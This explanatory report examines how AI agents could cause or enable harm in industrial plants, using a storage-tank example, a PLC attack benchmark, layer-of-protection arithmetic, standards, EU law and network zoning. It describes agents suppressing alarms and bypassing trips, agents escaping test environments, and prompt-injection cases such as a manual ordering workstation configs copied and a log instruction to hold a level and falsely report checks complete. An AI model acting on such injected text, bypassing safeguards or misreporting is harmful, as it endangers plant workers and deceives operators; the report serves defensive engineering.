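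Attackers did reach equipment elsewhere in 2026. CISA reported that they had targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems at US water utilities in July alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. They locked operators out of PLCs or cut the PLCs off from the network. Some utilities had to run their plants by hand for long periods, and some customers had to boil their water. In October, Help Net Security reported pressure loss and flooding at utilities in at least seven states over the previous six months. It also reported that a gas-turbine power plant in the UK had been offline for four days. Nobody had publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI.

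AI may still have had a part in them. On 19 August, five US government bodies warned that hackers were trying to break into Siemens PLCs and were using AI to reduce the time and expertise needed (Khaleej Times, *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, 2026). The agencies called it an active threat, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware describes the hackers as Iranian, but Khaleej Times calls them unidentified and notes that officials had not formally linked Iran to the recent attacks on water systems. If investigators can't determine who carried out an attack, they may well be unable to tell whether a model wrote part of the code.

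None of the events described here is a confirmed case of an AI agent causing physical harm in a working plant, either as an attacker or by mistake. This is only limited evidence of safety, because few plants appear to have given agents direct write access to their control systems, so there have been few opportunities for an accident. An agent's part in an accident could also go unrecognised, because if an operator enters a bad setpoint that an agent suggested, the control system records the operator's name. Outside industry, where agents have had much more freedom, some have already broken out of their test environments.

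### Does a lack of process knowledge protect plants?

Kaspersky, a security company, reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and described many modern attempts to attack industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Drawing on the review, Help Net Security argues more broadly that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but few attackers know which command would wreck the machinery. If so, a language model trained on a great many engineering texts could supply that knowledge and remove the main barrier that has kept such attacks rare.

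An intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in the refrigeration system so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder had to know that compressors can't survive liquid, as well as how to send the command.

The article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants, which deleted itself before doing anything. But ZionSiphon failed because of a programming error, and some of its other parts were unfinished. Its developers apparently wanted to raise the chlorine, flow and pressure. They seem to have lacked programming skill more than knowledge of water treatment, and language models already provide programming help.

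The July attacks on US water utilities are even harder to fit into the argument about process knowledge. Locking operators out of a PLC takes very little knowledge of water systems, yet customers had to boil their water. Access can be enough to cause ordinary disruption, and process knowledge probably matters most to an attacker who wants to destroy a particular machine.

PLCBench allows a rough comparison of the two barriers. Of the 165 runs that failed, 98 stopped before the agent could read a single valid value from the PLC, and 62 stopped after it had changed a value the process uses. More runs therefore failed at access, but almost all of those failures came from two of the four PLCs. On the other two, nearly every agent got a reading, and most of the remaining failures had to do with the process. In a separate comparison, 64% of relevant writes had the intended effect when agents could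 see more of what was happening inside the process, compared with 44% when they could see less.

GPT 5.5, the strongest model, had little trouble with this second barrier. It reached the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs where it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. It may have succeeded partly by trial and error, which works in a simulation that resets after every run. In a real plant, each failed attempt could set off an alarm or make an operator suspicious. The need for process knowledge therefore still gives plants some protection from attackers, though probably less than when every attacker had to find an engineer.

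An attacker who doesn't understand refrigeration will probably fail to destroy a plant's compressors, but the same ignorance makes a maintenance agent more dangerous, because the agent already has permission to change the valves and could cause harm by mistake. The control loop might correct most of the agent's wrong commands, as it corrected many in PLCBench. But nobody has measured that share for commands sent by mistake, and the benchmark's figures can't be used as an estimate, because its agents were aiming for one particular harmful state and a mistake can lead to any of them.

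### A forecast for 2028

In February 2026 Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its stated reasoning is that AI models are so complex that even their developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do, and that a model that helps balance a power grid could mistake ordinary demand for instability and disconnect whole regions.

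The mechanism is believable, since a much simpler rule made the data centres in northern Virginia leave the grid together. But that doesn't tell us when such a failure would happen or how likely it is. Small failures are usually more common than national ones, so if Gartner is right, we would expect reports of AI-caused stoppages at single plants well before 2028. The absence of such reports so far is some evidence against the forecast, though it would be stronger evidence if plants had to publish the cause of every stoppage, including short ones that injured nobody.

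## Which protective layers would stop a wrong command, and when do they fail together?

If an agent sends the example tank a wrong setpoint, the first protection is any limits in the PLC, followed by the alarm and the operator who answers it, then the automatic trip, and finally the wall around the tank. Any of these layers can fail, so the plant depends on them rarely failing at the same time, but an agent with access to several of them can make them fail together.

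### Limits inside the controller

If a PLC accepts only setpoints from 4 to 7.8 m and receives a request for 60 m, it can reject the request and keep the current setpoint of 6 m, or it can clamp the request to the nearest permitted value and fill the tank to 7.8 m. Rejecting is usually safer for an agent's commands, because a request for 60 m is a sign that something has gone wrong and there is no reason to think the planner wanted 7.8 m.

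The slow climb of 0.2 m an hour would pass a range check and a step check, but a limit on the distance from the normal level would catch it. If the PLC requires the operator's consent for any setpoint more than 0.5 m from the normal 6 m, the climb stops at 6.4 m. The PLC can also return to 6 m after 12 hours unless somebody renews the request, in case an agent leaves out an end time. The drawback is that raising the level to 7 m before a 300 m³ delivery would also need the operator's consent.

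These limits check commands, so they can't help when the inlet valve sticks open. They also work only if the agent can't change them, and an agent that can load a new PLC program can replace the one that contains the limits. At Buncefield, the COMAH Competent Authority found that all control-room staff could change any parameter in the gauging system, including the alarm settings. It saw no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an agent using a control-room account there could have changed them too.

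### The alarm, the trip and the wall

If a wrong command gets past the limits and the level reaches 8 m, the alarm sounds and the operator has 20 minutes before the tank overflows. Engineers often assume that the combination of alarm and operator response fails one time in ten if the operator has enough time. Under the safety standard IEC 61511, a plant can't claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a layer that runs on the ordinary control system.

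Engineers grade the trip by its safety integrity level (SIL). *Why to Fail Fast and Often* (Bhole, Sauter and colleagues, 2025) describes SIL as a measure of a safety function's reliability and capacity to reduce risk, on a scale from 1 to 4 (highest). For equipment that seldom has to act, each level corresponds to a range for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a layer doesn't work when needed.

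| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The example tank's trip has a 0.01 probability of failing when needed, on the border between levels 1 and 2. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for six months on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of the time. The probability depends on maintenance as well as hardware, so testing the same trip only every four years would raise it to 0.04.

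The last layer is usually purely physical. On a pressurised vessel it may be a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure is high enough to open it. An agent can't reprogram the valve, but engineers size it for a particular flow, and a valve sized for 600 m³ an hour may not cope with 900.

The example tank has no pressure to relieve, so its last layer is a containment wall, or bund. If the bund holds 1,100 m³, a little more than the full tank, the standard fault would fill it 110 minutes after the overflow began. A bund limits how far the liquid spreads, but it does little to contain vapour. At Buncefield, the vapour cloud spread to about 360 m across, well beyond the walls. Three of the walls also had no waterproof strips in their joints, so fuel and firefighting water ran out once the fire had damaged the sealant. Staff had noticed leaks in one of these walls before the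 accident but did not repair the leaks.

The official investigation's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* therefore mainly emphasize keeping liquid in the tank. In the example tank, the layers that do this are the limits, the alarm and the trip.

### Multiplying the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often all the layers fail at once. Bhole and colleagues place it after a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the process section by section and looks for possible deviations from the design, such as a level that rises too high. The analysts then multiply the yearly frequency of the first failure by each layer's probability of failure on demand.

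If the tank's level control fails 0.1 times a year, the alarm fails one time in 10 and the trip fails one time in 100, the tank will overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Now add an agent. The figures for the agent in this table are illustrative, because nobody has published measured ones.

| Case | Wrong level events a year | Chance the alarm fails | Chance the trip fails | One overflow in |
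|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 years |
| Agent writes setpoints | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Agent also filters alarms | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Agent has also bypassed the trip in one event in ten | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | about 9 years |

The 0.109 in the last row is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, because the trip is certain to fail in the tenth of events where the agent has bypassed it. The agent's rows leave out ordinary control failures, which would still occur and make the totals slightly worse.

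One false entry in the shared file of plant facts could produce all three failures, which is a reason to assume that the alarm fails whenever an agent filters it. Suppose the entry is again that the displayed level is 1.5 m too high. The agent requests a higher setpoint to compensate. When the alarm sounds at 8 m, the agent calculates that the true level is 6.5 m and suppresses the alarm as false. If it also manages maintenance and applies the same correction to the trip's sensor, it might bypass the trip, as technicians do during tests, to avoid what looks like a needless shutdown.

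A trip ten times as reliable would only change the last row from one overflow in 9.2 years to one in 9.9, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the bypass. Removing the agent's access to the alarm and the trip would return the overflow rate to the one in the second row. If limits in the PLC then stopped nine in ten wrong commands, the agent would cause one overflow in 10,000 years, as often as ordinary control failures do.

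A plant may still have good reasons to let an agent filter alarms, because operators can be flooded with them, as they were at Milford Haven. A sensible compromise is to let the agent sort the minor alarms while the 8 m alarm goes straight to the operator.

The first row is also too optimistic, because no two layers in a real plant are fully independent. Suppose a plant has two trips that each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both trips fail one time in 10,000. If 5% of each trip's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mistake in the test procedure, both fail about six times in 10,000. IEC 61511 requires designers to assess these common-cause failures, considering whether the layers are separate from one another and from the control system. That assessment should also cover the agent's account, along with shared sensors and power supplies.

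### Two plants where safeguards failed or came under attack

The tank at Buncefield had three high-level alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three took their reading from the same gauge, so when it stuck, none could sound. An analyst who treated them as independent layers, each failing one time in ten, would have expected all three to fail together only one time in 1,000.

The independent high-level switch was separate equipment, but it failed because of its test procedure. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after each test. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering and didn't fit it. Each test could therefore leave the switch inoperable, whereas the calculation with yearly tests assumes that each test leaves it working.

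The same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently inoperable, so each weakness made the site more dependent on the other device. The site had also used the tank for about three months in 2004 even though people knew its earlier switch did not work, and it ran another busy petrol tank without a working switch for at least nine months.

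According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the installed gauging software could also raise an alarm if a tank's level moved differently from what the operator had entered, but nobody had set this up correctly for the tank that overflowed.

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders placed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers' key switch was reportedly set to allow programming. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt.

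Triton shows that a trip built from programmable equipment can fail through its program as well as its hardware. Someone with access to both the control system and the safety system can cause a dangerous condition and also remove the protection against it. The intruders had to break in to get that access, but an agent running on a workstation that programs both the PLC and the trip would already have it. The case is not evidence of how often an agent would misuse that access by accident. The plant shut down safely, which supports using equipment that stops the process when it detects a fault in itself.

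### Human approval

Requiring an operator to approve each command could add another layer of protection. CISA and its partner agencies argue that human oversight catches errors and keeps operators in practice for emergencies. An operator may also know things that aren't built into fixed limits, for instance that a big customer cancelled that morning.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automation over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found this bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded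 that training and instructions could not prevent it.

Frequent requests create a second problem, approval fatigue. The closest well-studied case is hospital software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because many alerts were irrelevant, but a person who dismisses nearly every warning can easily dismiss the one that matters. Neither the flight task nor the hospital software involved an agent that explains itself in fluent sentences. Such explanations could strengthen automation bias, or weaken it if they expose the mistake.

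If the agent at the tank requests a new setpoint every hour and is dangerously wrong once a year, the operator receives 8,759 acceptable requests for every dangerous one. Checking each request for one minute would take 146 hours a year. Few operators would still be checking carefully when the dangerous request arrived.

Approval and alarm response can also fail together, because the same operator often handles both. If each fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 100. But an operator who has accepted the agent's explanation that the sensor reads too high is likely to distrust the alarm for the same reason. If the operator ignores the alarm after half of the wrong approvals, both fail one time in 20.

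A plant can make operator approval more useful by requiring it less often. If the PLC handles small changes within fixed limits, the operator might see ten unusual requests a year instead of thousands. The operator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. At the tank, that could mean sending somebody to look at the level. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds or separate sensors to decide when a person must step in. Without such measures, it would be hard to justify crediting approval with a full tenfold reduction in risk.

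### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance lets a complex controller run the process until the process nears a limit, then switches to a simple controller. Engineers can't check every output of a language-model agent in advance, but they can verify a few lines of logic that close a valve.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that describes a design in which a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour and switches to a back-up built without AI. The back-up may be another controller or a simple safe action, such as cutting the power. In a related design, a supervising function continually restricts the AI to a range of safe outputs.

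The tank's monitor has to switch early enough for the back-up to succeed. Suppose the largest possible surplus is 900 m³ an hour, which raises the level 15 cm a minute. If the monitor checks the level every minute and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, the level could rise another 45 cm after it reaches the switching point. To keep the level from rising above the 8 m alarm, the monitor must switch at 7.55 m. If engineers had assumed the standard surplus of 600 m³ an hour, they would have chosen 7.7 m, and the largest surplus could then raise the level to 8.15 m.

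Switching too early is also a problem, because with a switching point of 6.5 m the agent could never build up stock for a large delivery. TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can make an AI system behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the AI system.

The arrangement also needs a reliable level measurement. A monitor that relied only on a stuck gauge like Buncefield's would register a steady level and never switch to the back-up. It could detect the problem by comparing the gauge reading with the measured flows. In the standard fault the level should rise 10 cm a minute, so a reading that hasn't changed for five minutes is 50 cm wrong, and the back-up can close the inlet.

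The back-up also needs a safe action it can take. Closing the inlet works for a storage tank, but if the tank supplies a reactor with cooling water, the monitor needs a lower limit too, and the back-up needs another source of water. Once the back-up has taken over, a person should decide when to return control. Otherwise the agent could send the same wrong setpoint as soon as the level fell, and control would keep switching between the agent and the back-up.

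Engineers can build the monitor with AI, but then they have to show that it is independent enough of the system it watches. TR 5469 also describes monitors that look for unusual inputs, since nobody can verify how a model will behave on data unlike its training data. Spotting unusual inputs seems difficult for an agent that reads maintenance notes, because normal English has no clear boundary. Checking the level and the valve is easier, and it works whatever caused the mistake. But if the monitor runs in the tank's PLC and uses the PLC's sensor, it belongs to the control layer, and the plant still needs a separate trip.

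### What the technical standards cover

TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI, and that some forbade it. It classifies AI into levels by its role in relation to a safety function. The examples here apply those levels to the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automatic decisions | A model decides when the trip closes the inlet |
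| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses wear in the trip's valve |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | An agent helps to write the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent writes setpoints |
| D | Outside it, with no effect because of separation and control of its behaviour | An agent reads exported data |

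Level C is the most relevant level for a setpoint agent. TR 5469's example is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the agent did in the second row of the overflow calculation.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and extra methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when ISO and IEC published the report. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall into Class II or III. An agent built on a large language model seems closer to Class III, because engineers can't specify its correct behaviour for every possible input. There is therefore no recognised way to show that the agent is safe enough at Levels A to C. The practical alternative is to move it towards Level D, with limits and separation that engineers can verify without examining the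 model.

TR 5469 allows AI to keep learning during operation only at Level D. The same caution would make sense for an agent that keeps adding to a file of plant facts, because its behaviour changes after testing even though its model isn't retrained.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements, including for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* covers examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Until ISO and IEC publish the requirements, a plant can use TR 5469 to organise its reasoning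 but can't claim certification against it.

### What EU law counts as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in products such as lifts, if EU product law requires a third party to assess the product. They also include AI safety components used to run critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A waterworks could therefore fall under the Act because of its AI system, even if it had bought no regulated product.

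The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the law moves the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure group and 2 August 2028 for products.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as optimisation, automation or convenience don't qualify. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the narrowing provisions apply from 2 August 2028.

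EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own sector's law, so the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly. In principle, manufacturers should not have to assess the same AI component twice. Under the regulation, the sector laws are expected to adopt corresponding requirements in due course.

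Under a test based on intended purpose, suppliers don't have to treat every energy-saving program as safety equipment, and they can classify a product before they know where a customer will install it. But the legal category can fail to match the physical risk. If a supplier sold the tank's setpoint agent only as an optimiser, it would probably not count as a safety component, although in the example it makes the trip act ten times as often. An alarm filter is harder to classify, because a supplier could describe it as a convenience or as a way to help operators notice danger. A water company that analysed only the agents legally classed as safety components could therefore miss the one that sends the wrong command.

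## What do zones and conduits imply for an agent's access?

Engineers can verify which equipment an agent can reach, even if they can't verify how its model will behave. The main standard for limiting that reach is ISA/IEC 62443, an international series on industrial control system security. It divides a plant into zones, groups of assets with the same security requirements, and conduits, the controlled communication channels between zones. For example, a firewall between the office network and the operators' screens forms part of a conduit. The first parts of the series appeared in 2007, long before language-model agents, so engineers at each plant have to work out where an agent fits.

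### Dividing the tank plant

Part 3-2 of the series, published by the international standards body IEC (2020), lists the main tasks in dividing a system into zones and conduits. Engineers define the system they are studying, do a rough initial risk assessment, and then partition the system. They assess the risk for each zone and conduit in more detail, set a target security level for each, and document the security requirements. Finally, the managers accountable for the plant have to approve the results.

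At the tank plant, the definition of the system has to include the agent, the files it keeps and the model it runs on, which may be in a supplier's data centre. The first risk assessment can start from the worst outcome that each connection allows, such as an overflow if the agent can send any setpoint, so it doesn't need an error rate for the agent.

ISA's published contents page for Part 3-2 lists separate rules for business, safety-related, temporarily connected and wireless equipment, and for devices that connect through outside networks. If a plant can't separate its safety equipment from the rest of a zone, it has to treat the whole zone as safety-related. So an engineering workstation that programs both the tank's PLC and its trip belongs with the safety equipment, and so does any agent running on it.

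One possible division of the tank plant looks like this.

| Zone | Assets |
|---|---|
| Business | The planner's PC, email, the delivery schedule |
| Exchange | A copy of the historian, a queue for proposals |
| Supervision | The historian, the operator's screen, the 8 m alarm |
| Engineering | The workstation that programs the PLC |
| Control | The PLC, its level sensor, the inlet valve |
| Safety | The trip's own sensor, logic and valve |
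| Temporary | A visiting technician's laptop |
| Agent | The agent's software and the notes it keeps |

Network engineers call the exchange zone a demilitarised zone, or DMZ. Computers on either side can leave or collect data there, but they can't connect directly to computers on the other side.

### Seven requirements and four levels

IEC explains that Part 3-3 of the series groups its technical rules under seven foundational requirements. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists all seven. The questions in the table apply them to an agent at the tank.

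| Foundational requirement | Question for the tank plant |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Can the system tell the agent's account from the operator's? |
| Use control | May that account write a setpoint, or only read the level? |
| System integrity | Could somebody alter a command on its way, or the rules that check it? |
| Data confidentiality | Who can read the plant data that the agent sends to its model? |
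| Restricted data flow | Does any route lead from the agent to the trip? |
| Timely response to events | Does anyone notice when the system rejects the agent's requests? |
| Resource availability | Can the operator still control the tank if the agent floods the network? |

The security level specifies how capable a violator the zone or conduit must withstand. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a supplier's summary, describes the levels by the violator's skill, motivation and resources.

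| Level | Violation | Skill | Motivation | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | No attack skills | None, a mistake | One individual |
| 2 | Intentional, by simple means | General | Low | Low |
| 3 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | Moderate, such as a hacker group |
| 4 | A sophisticated campaign | Specific to industrial control | High | Extensive, such as a state's |

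A plant sets a target security level for each zone and conduit and compares it with the level it has achieved. An old PLC without passwords may fall far short of its target, in which case the conduit in front of it has to provide the missing protection.

### The agent's own zone

Every asset in a control system has to be in some zone, according to a white paper by the network supplier Cisco (2022). An agent is a poor fit for the supervision zone, where the historian it reads sits, because the assets in a zone should have the same security requirements and the agent's differ from those of an operator's screen. Its supplier may replace the model several times a year, and its behaviour depends on whatever text it reads. If the agent has its own zone, it gets no access merely by sharing a zone with other equipment.

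The next step is to list the agent's conduits. A network diagram is a poor guide to them because one line can represent several kinds of access. For example, the historian's server might accept both requests for readings and corrections to readings over the same connection. An agent with both permissions could then rewrite the data that an optimiser uses. Treating each credential or tool the agent holds as a separate conduit is safer, which in this case would mean one conduit for reading levels and another for correcting them.

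Treating each of an agent's tools as a conduit is stricter than the standard's wording. *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a guest post for the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, defines a conduit as a group of assets that are used only for communication and share the same security requirements. A single tool is closer to what ISA calls a channel, a specific logical or physical link between assets. The stricter reading produces a longer list of conduits, but an engineer can grant, refuse or withdraw each one separately.

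### Three patterns of access

The tank plant could connect its agent in three ways. The table lists the permitted flows for each one, and all other flows are blocked.

| Flow | One-way export | Queued proposals | Bounded writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian to exchange zone to agent | Readings | Readings | Readings |
| Agent to the operator's queue | None | Proposals on a fixed form | Proposals outside the broker's limits |
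| Agent to broker | None | None | One number, the requested level |
| Broker to PLC | None | None | One setpoint, within limits |
| Operator to PLC | As before | As before | As before |
| Agent to engineering workstation | None | None | None |
| Agent to safety zone | None | None | None |

In a one-way export, the historian sends a copy of its readings to the exchange zone every five minutes, and the agent reads the copy. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, recommends this arrangement for sharing plant data. For stronger protection, the plant can use a data diode, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so it can't let a command back in as a misconfigured firewall might.

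This pattern also prevents a failure like the one at Browns Ferry, where network traffic disabled the pump controllers, because the agent's queries reach only the copy, however often it repeats them. But the agent has to work with old data. In the standard fault, the level rises 50 cm in five minutes, so the copy is useful for a weekly report but not for responding to an alarm. A diode also can't stop people from acting on a misleading report.

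With *queued proposals*, the agent fills in a form with the proposed level, the start and end times, and a reason. The form waits in the exchange zone until the operator's screen fetches it. If the operator agrees, they enter the setpoint. The agent would use this route to propose raising the tank level to 7 m before a 300 m³ delivery.

To make the operator's check more useful, the screen should show the live level beside the proposal, because the agent calculated from readings that may be minutes old. The proposal should also expire, so that an operator can't approve it after the customer has already collected the liquid.

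With *bounded writes*, the agent sends a requested level to a broker, a fixed program that passes only requests that meet preset rules. The tank's broker accepts levels from 5.5 to 6.5 m and allows a total change of at most 0.1 m in any ten minutes. It reads the current setpoint from the PLC rather than from the agent.

| Request | Setpoint in the PLC | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 6 m | Rejected, out of range |
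| 7.5 m, to correct a supposed sensor error | 6 m | Rejected, out of range |
| 6.4 m | 6 m | Rejected, the change is too large |
| 6.1 m | 6 m | Passed |
| 6.2 m, five minutes later | 6.1 m | Rejected, 0.2 m in under ten minutes |
| 6.9 m | 7 m, set by the operator | Rejected, out of range |

The last row shows a useful side effect. Once the operator has chosen 7 m, the agent can't undo that decision, because every value it could send is either out of range or too large a change.

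The limits also cap the harm a wrong setpoint can do. The agent needs at least 40 minutes to move the setpoint from 6 to 6.5 m, which adds 50 m³ to the tank. If the standard fault then begins, the alarm sounds after 15 minutes, the trip acts after 25 and the tank overflows after 35. Even the worst setpoint the broker allows therefore shortens the time to overflow by only five minutes from the original 40. The reduction is the same whether the agent misread a log, received false data or chose badly.

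The agent could still cause harm within the limits. For example, it could switch the setpoint between 6 and 6.1 m every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, and wear out the inlet valve. A daily limit on the number of changes would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the problem and sets one.

### What makes the broker hold

The broker only works if the agent has no other route to the PLC. Many controllers obey any correctly formed command, so the network must block all traffic from the agent's zone to the PLC and let only the broker send setpoints to the PLC. The agent must also be unable to edit the broker's rules.

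The broker should write a new command instead of forwarding the agent's. The tank's broker accepts one number from the agent and adds the setpoint's address itself, so the agent can't send the number to the wrong tank. NCSC uses the term "brokered connection" for a looser arrangement, in which an intermediary relays an outside party's connection to the equipment. A relayed session suits a supplier's engineer who needs to see a whole screen, but an agent could use every function the session offers.

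*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US government departments and agencies, describes a similar restriction at the controller. Some equipment lets engineers set read and write permissions for each data point. The broker's account could then be allowed to write only the level setpoint. On an older PLC without this feature, the broker and the firewall have to enforce the restriction by themselves.

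NCSC wants the OT side to start every connection, so that the plant has no open port for outsiders to try. The broker can do this by regularly collecting requests from a mailbox in the exchange zone. But the data flow still isn't one-way, because the agent's number travels inwards over the outbound connection. Adding a second diode for the return journey wouldn't solve this. NCSC advises against using a diode in each direction with ordinary software to process what comes in, because untrusted content still reaches the trusted side.

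Finally, the plant has to keep running if the broker fails. The standard protects "essential functions", which ISAGCA's *Webinar* describes as those needed for health, safety, the environment and equipment availability, including the operator's ability to see and control the equipment. The operator's commands therefore shouldn't pass through the broker. If the broker stops, the PLC holds its last setpoint, and the operator can still change it.

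### A conduit can't tell whether a command is wise

A conduit can check who sent a command, whether the sender has permission and whether the command has the right form. NCSC recommends checking messages against a schema, which precisely defines their allowed structure and values, and rejecting any that don't match. It also describes firewalls that inspect the content of industrial messages and can distinguish read requests from write requests.

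These checks don't show whether the command suits the plant's situation. Suppose the agent confuses two dates and lowers the setpoint to 5.5 m the day before a big delivery, when the tank should be filling up. The broker passes every step because the account is genuine, the form is correct and each step is small enough. A 300 m³ delivery would then leave the tank at 2.5 m, compared with 3 m if it had started at the normal level or 4 m if the agent had asked for 7 m.

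Engineers can add rules about the process, such as having the broker reject commands to raise the level while an alarm is active or when the sensor disagrees with the measured flows. But writing these rules requires knowledge of the tank, and each rule covers only a situation that someone foresaw. In practice, the broker limits how much harm an unwise command can do, and the operator still has to judge whether a command is wise.

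### Instructions inside permitted data

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read. A language model processes its owner's instructions together with the text it looks up, and it can mistake that text for instructions from its owner. An email, log entry or PDF can change what an agent does even though the file contains no malicious program for a virus scanner to detect.

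Zentera, which sells access controls, gives an invented example in *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*. A maintenance agent at a chemical plant has permission to read the historian. It also reads a supplier's equipment manual that contains a hidden instruction to look for engineering workstations and copy their configuration files. The agent tries but fails because the network has no route from its zone to the workstations.

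The example shows what zones do well, but the company chose a case that suits its product. The hidden instruction required an action outside the agent's permissions. If the action had used a connection the agent already had, such as the one to the broker, every firewall would have let the command through. At the tank, for example, the agent could read an instruction in a maintenance log to hold the level at 6.5 m and report that all checks were complete.

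A data diode doesn't stop a hidden instruction in a log entry from reaching the agent, because the entry travels in the permitted direction, out of the plant. With one-way export, the agent can't send a command back, so the instruction can only distort a report. With queued proposals, it can mislead the operator. With bounded writes, it can move the setpoint, but only between 5.5 and 6.5 m.

A plant can reduce the risk by keeping free text away from any agent with write access. The agent that uses the broker would receive only levels, flows and times, which can be false but can't contain instructions. A second agent, without write access, would read the logs and emails. If it has to pass something to the first agent, it should use a form with numbers and a fixed list of reasons, because a summary in ordinary sentences could include the hidden instruction.

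The agent was attractive because it could read "big customer drawing 300 m³ this afternoon" and act on it. With this separation, the numbers-only agent can't do that, so the plant would have to route such requests through the operator's queue.

The same weakness exists without an attacker. An agent might read an old work order that says "lower to 5.5 m for inspection" and follow it months after the inspection. CISA's AI guidance of December 2025 lists prompt injection as an AI-specific risk and recommends regular tests with simulated attacks, but it doesn't explain how an injected instruction would pass from one zone to another.

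### One agent in several zones

Zones limit damage by keeping problems where they start, but an agent with tools in several zones can reconnect those zones. Suppose the tank's agent can read and write in the planner's email, the maintenance system, the proposal queue and the broker. The firewall diagram shows four separate connections, each justified. But the agent can carry information from any of the four systems to any other, which creates 4 × 3 = 12 one-way routes, including one from an outsider's email to the tank's setpoint.

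Having many connections isn't unusual. ISAGCA notes that a PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits, and Booz Allen's test factory had a gateway with live sessions to 14 devices. But a PLC follows a fixed program, which engineers can read, to determine what passes from one connection to another, while an agent decides this anew each time.

Removing write permissions is the quickest way to reduce the number of routes. If the agent has read-only access to three of the four systems and can write only to the broker, three routes remain instead of 12, and all of them end at the same fixed limits. The plant could also use a separate agent for each zone, but this helps only if the agents don't share a memory file or message board that would reconnect the zones.

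Separate identities help for the same reason. CISA's zero-trust guide advises against connecting the login systems for IT and OT, so an account from the office network should not work in the plant. In its AI guidance, CISA adds that logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Investigators could then tell whether an agent or the operator chose a setpoint.

New agents can also appear inside existing zones without anyone deciding to install them. Zentera points out that in April 2026 Microsoft made agent functions the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for many business customers, so an engineering workstation with those programs could have gained an agent through an ordinary update. If the workstation has no internet connection, the agent probably can't reach its model and won't work. If the workstation is online, the agent may have the same access as the logged-in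 engineer.

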